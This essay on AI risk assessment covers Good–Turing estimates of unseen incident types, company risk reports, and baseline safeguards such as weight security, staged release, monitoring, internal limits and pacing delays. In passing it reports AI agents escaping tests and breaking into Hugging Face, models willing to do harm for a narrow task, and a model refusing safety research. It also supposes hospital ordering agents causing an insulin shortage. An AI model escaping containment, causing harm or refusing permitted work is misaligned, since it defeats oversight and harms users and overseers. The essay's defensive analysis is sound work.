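Safety margins work better in nuclear plants than in AI because many different nuclear accidents cause damage in the same physical way. A containment building that can hold twice the pressure of the worst accident in the analysis will probably also survive an unforeseen accident, if the threat to the building is pressure. No AI test score is related to most kinds of harm in this way. An AI company gets closer to the nuclear case if it sets the margin on something that many harms require, such as how much money an agent can spend or how many outside systems it can reach.

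### Counting what has appeared once

In 1953, I. J. Good published a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents involving its model and sorted them into 13 types.

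| Times each type occurred | Number of types | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Six types occurred once, so the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. If we pick one incident from the record at random, there is a 15% chance that it is one of those six, in which case its type doesn't appear among the other 39. The next incident should be of a new type about as often, provided it comes from the same source as the rest. The estimate is rough because there are so few incidents, and an approximate 95% interval runs from zero to about 33%.

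The method has a practical use in software testing, where programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of random inputs to a piece of software to see whether it crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) treats each input as an observation and each behaviour of the software as a species. If a million inputs have produced five behaviours exactly once, the next input has about a five-in-a-million chance of producing a new one. Any undiscovered bug is presumably among the unseen behaviours, so that figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a bug. An engineer can stop testing when this limit is low enough.

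Many fuzzers change their inputs during a test to follow up interesting results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the usual risk estimates are substantially too low for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given bug rises during the test. An engineer who relied on these estimates might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. Automated auditors of AI models also follow up leads, so the same bias could affect risk estimates based on their audits.

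For AI incidents, conditions change for other reasons too. The 40 incidents might come from a year when people mostly chatted with the model. If the company then lets it place orders and run code, the 15% is based on conditions that no longer hold.

The incidents are not a random sample either, because companies run many more hacking exercises than tests of medical supply chains. The result also depends on how the analysts sort the incidents. If they group the six one-off incidents as "other misuse", no type has occurred only once, and the estimate falls from 15% to zero even though the model has not changed.

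The most serious problem is that Good–Turing estimates how often new types of incident occur, not how bad they are. Suppose an ordinary incident costs $10,000. If new types cost the same, they add 0.15 × $10,000, or $1,500, to the expected cost of the next incident. If one new type in a thousand causes $10 billion of damage, they add about $1.5 million. Both cases are consistent with the same 40 incidents. The records could never include a disaster large enough to destroy the company or kill the people who keep them.

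The estimate is therefore most useful for small, frequent faults. A company could calculate it each month from user reports and treat a rising share of one-off incidents as a sign that its categories are out of date. But it can't use a low estimate to show that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer than most company documents to an overall judgement of risk, because they cover all of its models, including those it uses only internally. But the February 2026 report addressed only four categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that concentrating on a few risks would produce more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that some of those safeguards would also help against other risks.

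Anthropic chose the four threats by looking for high likelihood combined with high potential damage, and for a clear role for AI. It sometimes roughly estimated expected damage and sometimes reasoned informally. It also checked threats against history, and gave lower priority to attacks that had been rare or less damaging in the past unless it had specific reasons to expect AI to change that. This is a good way to rank familiar threats, but it counts against unprecedented ones. Anthropic partly makes up for this by giving more weight to prevention where early warning signs are hard to get.

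The report rates the four categories between "very low" and "low", the last "with substantial uncertainty". It then concludes that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI pass a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic infers that the total risk is acceptable from the low risk in each priority category, without allowing for risks outside those categories, although it mentions the acceleration of AI progress as a caveat that is hard to analyse.

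The February report contains some evidence about how much Anthropic's searches miss. Anthropic says the non-catastrophic problems it saw in released models had generally shown up in testing beforehand. The closest thing to an exception was Claude Opus 4.5's occasional refusal to help with safety research, which UK AISI found before release. By counting such cases, a company could estimate the share of faults its testing overlooks. But the estimate would apply to faults that users notice and report, and a rare or well-hidden fault might be much harder to find.

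In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk while saying that its own arguments "likely still support" the rating of "very low". The Next Web reports that the change reflected uncertainty, not new evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2, which is unreleased, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Raising a rating to allow for uncertainty is reasonable, and few companies do it in public. The adjustment would be more useful if Anthropic stated how large it was and how much of it was for pathways missing from the analysis.

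Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 check the August draft against internal messages, documents and code, to see whether the report left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. Such a check can find what Drouin and colleagues would call known gaps, but it is much less likely to find a danger that nobody at the company has written about.

Outside reviewers have found at least one gap in Anthropic's risk reports. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) noted that the report omitted the possibility of a dangerous acceleration before full automation, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version. How much reviewers can find depends on their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely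 on Anthropic's internal version. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data.

According to Brinsa, METR objected partly because Anthropic's public report gave an uncertain estimate of the speed-up simply as less than two, the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the best estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was more likely too high, and the true centre is 1.8, the chance is still about 25%. In both cases the true figure is probably below two, but a company that waits until it is probably above two has no safety margin. Anthropic reported the estimate this way for a risk it had listed, measured and discussed with outside experts. Its allowance for unlisted risks deserves at least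 as much scrutiny, because there is much less evidence to check it against.

### Putting a number on ignorance

Many people would object to estimating unlisted risk at all. Two careful analysts could look at the same model and put the chance of a catastrophe from an unknown cause at 0.01% and 10%, and no test would show who was closer. If the listed risks add up to 0.5%, the total is either 0.51% or 10.5%, so the guess matters far more than the careful work on listed risks. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes these easy to defend. This is easiest with unlisted risk, because nobody can point to a wrong step in the argument.

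The usual reply is that a company still makes a judgement about unlisted risk when it refuses to put a number on it. Koessler and colleagues note that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. If its limit is 1% and its listed risks come to 0.6%, releasing the model amounts to treating the unlisted risk as no more than 0.4%. Leaving the unlisted risk out of the sum means treating it as zero, which almost nobody would defend.

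This reply is right, but a release implies only a ceiling on the unlisted risk, and only if the company has stated a limit. A release doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk well enough to decide whether it is under that ceiling.

The objections are strongest against using a low number to justify a release, and much weaker against writing down a range and the reasons for it. If several people who don't report to the release team independently gave ranges, and most of these extended above 0.4%, the board would know that its decision depended on the unlisted risk. It could then require more from the company before going ahead. Running the listed tests again would do little to narrow the range, so the company would have to search for new hazards or add protections that work without anyone knowing what the hazard is. A reassuring range would not excuse the company from any other safeguard.

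## Safeguards that apply at every capability level

A baseline safeguard is one that a company applies to every frontier model, whichever capability levels the model has reached. It can work against an unforeseen danger because it limits something that many different harms depend on, such as broad access to the model, the speed at which it acts, the amount it can do before a person checks, or actions that no one can undo.

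Suppose the software of the hospital agents that empty the warehouses of insulin in one morning had limited each agent to twice its hospital's usual monthly order, a rule engineers wrote to catch typing errors. The agents buy for a third of patients, so they would take two thirds of a month's national demand each month. Other buyers would take their usual two thirds, and the wholesalers' two months of stock would last about six weeks. The limit would gain that time without anybody having to foresee a medicine shortage, but the time would help only if somebody used it to find out why the orders had doubled.

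### Security of the weights

Protection against theft depends very little on predicting what harm a model could cause. On RAND's five-level scale, level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Google DeepMind placed a level 2+ between them, and its extra measures may include a team for insider risks, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response.

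Google DeepMind specifies no minimum security level for models below its CCLs. If a model has reached only a tracked level, the company has to judge the model's security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models. A model that has reached no level gets Google's ordinary security, which the company describes as state of the art. That security may be very good, but Google has not stated a level that outsiders could hold it to.

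Weight security would not prevent the insulin shortage, because the hospitals are legitimate customers. It also doesn't stop people from copying a model's abilities through ordinary access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that extract one model's capabilities and reproduce them in another. Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. A 90% cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Anthropic also warns that companies have released such copies without comparably strong safeguards.

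### Staged release

Staged release limits how many people a model can harm before the company learns of a problem. If a harmful behaviour affects one user in 100,000 each month, releasing the model to a billion people at once would affect about 10,000 of them in the first month. If the company starts with 10,000 users instead, the chance that anyone is affected that month is only about 10%. When it expands to a million users, about ten people a month would be affected, which may be enough for the company to notice the problem and stop expanding.

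Staged release works for harms that start small and happen fairly often. It does much less for a harm that appears only at scale. In a trial at five hospitals, the ordering agents' behavior would have looked like careful stock-keeping. Staged release also can't help if the first case is a catastrophe, or if the harm happens during development.

A company can also release a model in stages by giving some users more access than others. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes trusted access among its safety and security mitigations. Vetting users reduces deliberate misuse of any kind, but a trusted user can still do harm by accident, as a hospital would if its use of the model caused a shortage.

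### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring can shorten how long a harm continues. For Argon, Google also lists monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts, and safeguards that act while the model is running. Whether monitoring catches an unlisted danger depends on what it looks for. For example, a program that looks for many accounts suddenly doing the same unusual thing might catch the insulin orders.

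Monitoring after the event is of little use against irreversible harm. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic distinguishes this monitoring from measures that block an action, and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

Once a company notices a problem, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI did this within days when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Leading models can be withdrawn too. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026.

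Withdrawing a model is most useful against harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual shift in how people use it. Withdrawal can't reverse insulin purchases that hospitals have already made, and it may cause harm if pharmacists have forgotten how to order without an agent. A company that relies on withdrawal should therefore keep an older model ready to take over, and practise the switch.

### Limits inside the company

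The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's own tests, so safeguards on customer use would not have stopped them. Limits on internal use include isolating models from the internet, restricting what they can change, and having people approve risky actions. These limits reduce the danger from models that escape or sabotage work, regardless of why they do it, but don't address harm that customers cause.

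Anthropic's Risk Report describes a review before each internal deployment, isolated environments for training and testing, review of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. The company considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about and from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm from pervasive hidden misalignment. This ordering is sensible, and it suggests that even general safeguards work less well against dangers their designers haven't identified.

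Google DeepMind (2026) considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough for now against insider misuse. But this judgement covers only the capability levels the company has listed. Background checks also can't detect a model that acts on its own aims.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July break-ins during hacking exercises to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models' reasoning may be hard to correct, but a properly isolated test environment would still have contained the models.

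### What the companies promise for every model

Google DeepMind's standard approach includes mitigations below its critical levels, as Flynn, King and Dragan noted in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), but its current framework doesn't specify a set of measures that every model must have. Google may well do more in practice, but the framework's rule accepts a model below every critical level whether or not Google does.

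Anthropic's policy used to set a clearer minimum. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the October 2024 version, which required all models of the time to meet the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard, and those with more dangerous capabilities to meet ASL-3. ASL-2 included training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic now assesses risk threat by threat, so it is harder to tell what the company must do for a model that poses none of the listed threats.

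### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and announced steps the company was taking voluntarily. Several of these principles and steps work without a predefined list of dangers.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has limited internal use of one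 frontier model during further testing and has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access".

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. This is close to a baseline safeguard, because it applies to every model that advances the frontier and limits the speed of AI research without anyone having to specify what might go wrong. However, Anthropic calls it an experiment. Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

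These measures probably delay dangerous capabilities by less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

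Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". The two claims may be compatible, because Amodei is discussing Anthropic's delay, while Lifland is discussing when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The next model could come out weeks late while research towards the following model is barely delayed.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period. Keeping to 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI progress at Anthropic would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence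 by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. By comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that shifting computing power away from capabilities research, with a cap of 15% from January 2027, would delay rapid AI-driven progress by a year.

Some critics think the measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use the time for their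 later training, as part of a normal cycle.

For unlisted dangers, though, the length of the delay matters less than how people use it. If METR's staff spend two weeks exploring a new model freely, they could find something that no capability test covers, while rerunning the listed tests would add very little. The 100 transferred staff may therefore matter more than the six weeks, since better security and monitoring will also protect later models.

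### Is a baseline worth its cost?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that baseline safeguards cost $50 million per model and that an unlisted severe harm would do $100 billion of damage. If the safeguards prevent a fifth of such harms, their expected benefit is $20 billion times the probability of the harm.

| Chance that a model causes an unlisted severe harm | Expected damage prevented | Benefit minus cost |
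|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2 million | −$48 million |
| 0.1% | $20 million | −$30 million |
| 0.25% | $50 million | 0 |
| 1% | $200 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |

The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance is above 0.25%. This break-even chance rises to 0.5% if they cost twice as much, and falls to 0.1% if they prevent half of the harms instead of a fifth. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the chance itself, which could easily cover the full range in the table, so a company could spend months improving its cost estimate and still not know whether the safeguards were worth it.

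The size of the harm is also uncertain. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the break-even chance is only 0.025%, and somebody who counts human extinction among the possible harms will favour almost any baseline that might help. The company's calculation may be very different from society's. If it can lose at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, the safeguards make financial sense for it only when the chance of harm is above 1.25%. This is a good reason not to let the company set the baseline alone.

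Cheap safeguards require less argument about probabilities because they can be worthwhile even when severe harm is unlikely. If a limit on agents' spending costs $1 million per model and prevents 5% of unlisted severe harms, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a harm is above 0.02%. The company could adopt measures like this first and debate probabilities only for expensive ones, such as long delays.

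The cost should include harm to innocent users. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of a billion daily conversations, it interrupts a million a day. At ten cents of lost time each, that is $36.5 million a year, nearly as much as the baseline in the example. Limits on scale are usually less disruptive because legitimate users rarely reach them. Most hospitals, for example, never try to double their insulin order. The cost of a delay is harder to estimate, since a model held back for six weeks might have helped find a new medicine.

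### Baselines built from known threats

A safeguard can apply to every model and still protect only against listed dangers, as Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of finding ways past these classifiers at least as well as all of its bug bounty participants combined. The company met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. But even a perfect filter for biological weapons would do nothing about the insulin shortage. Anthropic's pause on general releases has a similar weakness, because it lasts until the company's misuse classifiers improve, and they could improve greatly without anyone learning more about unlisted dangers.

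Even weight security depends on assumptions about who would want the model. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for its CBRN level partly because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it under that protection. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model with an unlisted dangerous capability, which might be most useful to a government with an excellent intelligence service.

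The objection is therefore right about content filters, partly right about security, and much weaker against limits on spending, access or speed. Someone has to choose those limits too, and a limit on orders won't stop an agent from doing damage by email. But choosing them requires only a rough idea of what models can affect, which is much easier to get than a complete list of what might go wrong.

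### When rivals protect less

A baseline is also weaker if a company can lower it whenever others do. Google DeepMind may reduce its recommended security for a model that has reached a critical level if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security. The reasoning is that a thief could use one of the other models instead.

This is reasonable for a capability the company has measured in both models. It assumes too much for an unlisted danger, because two models with the same scores on hacking and biology may differ in an ability nobody has tested. The weaker protection of a rival's model is then no reason to think the danger is already present in the world.

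Such clauses can also lower standards across the industry. If one company protects its model at level 3 and a rival protects a similar one at level 2, the first may decide that level 2 is enough. If a third company then publishes a comparable model with hardly any protection, the first two may weaken their protections as well. Google DeepMind says that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them. That is a strong argument for a common legal minimum, since a voluntary one may give little protection once a competitor ignores it.

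### Published weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its baseline safeguards. It can no longer release the model in stages, monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can remove the safeguards trained into it. Google DeepMind still allows a company to accept lower security if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, even for a model that has reached a critical level. If the company had left a danger off its list, it would have to weigh that danger against the known benefits.

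Publishing the weights has an advantage here, because thousands of outside researchers may find a danger that the company missed. But by then no one can recall the copies. A company could get some of this scrutiny while it can still withdraw the model by running it as a hosted service for a year, with free access for outside researchers, before publishing the weights. The year would give the company time to notice harms from ordinary use, but not harms that arise only once people can alter the weights.
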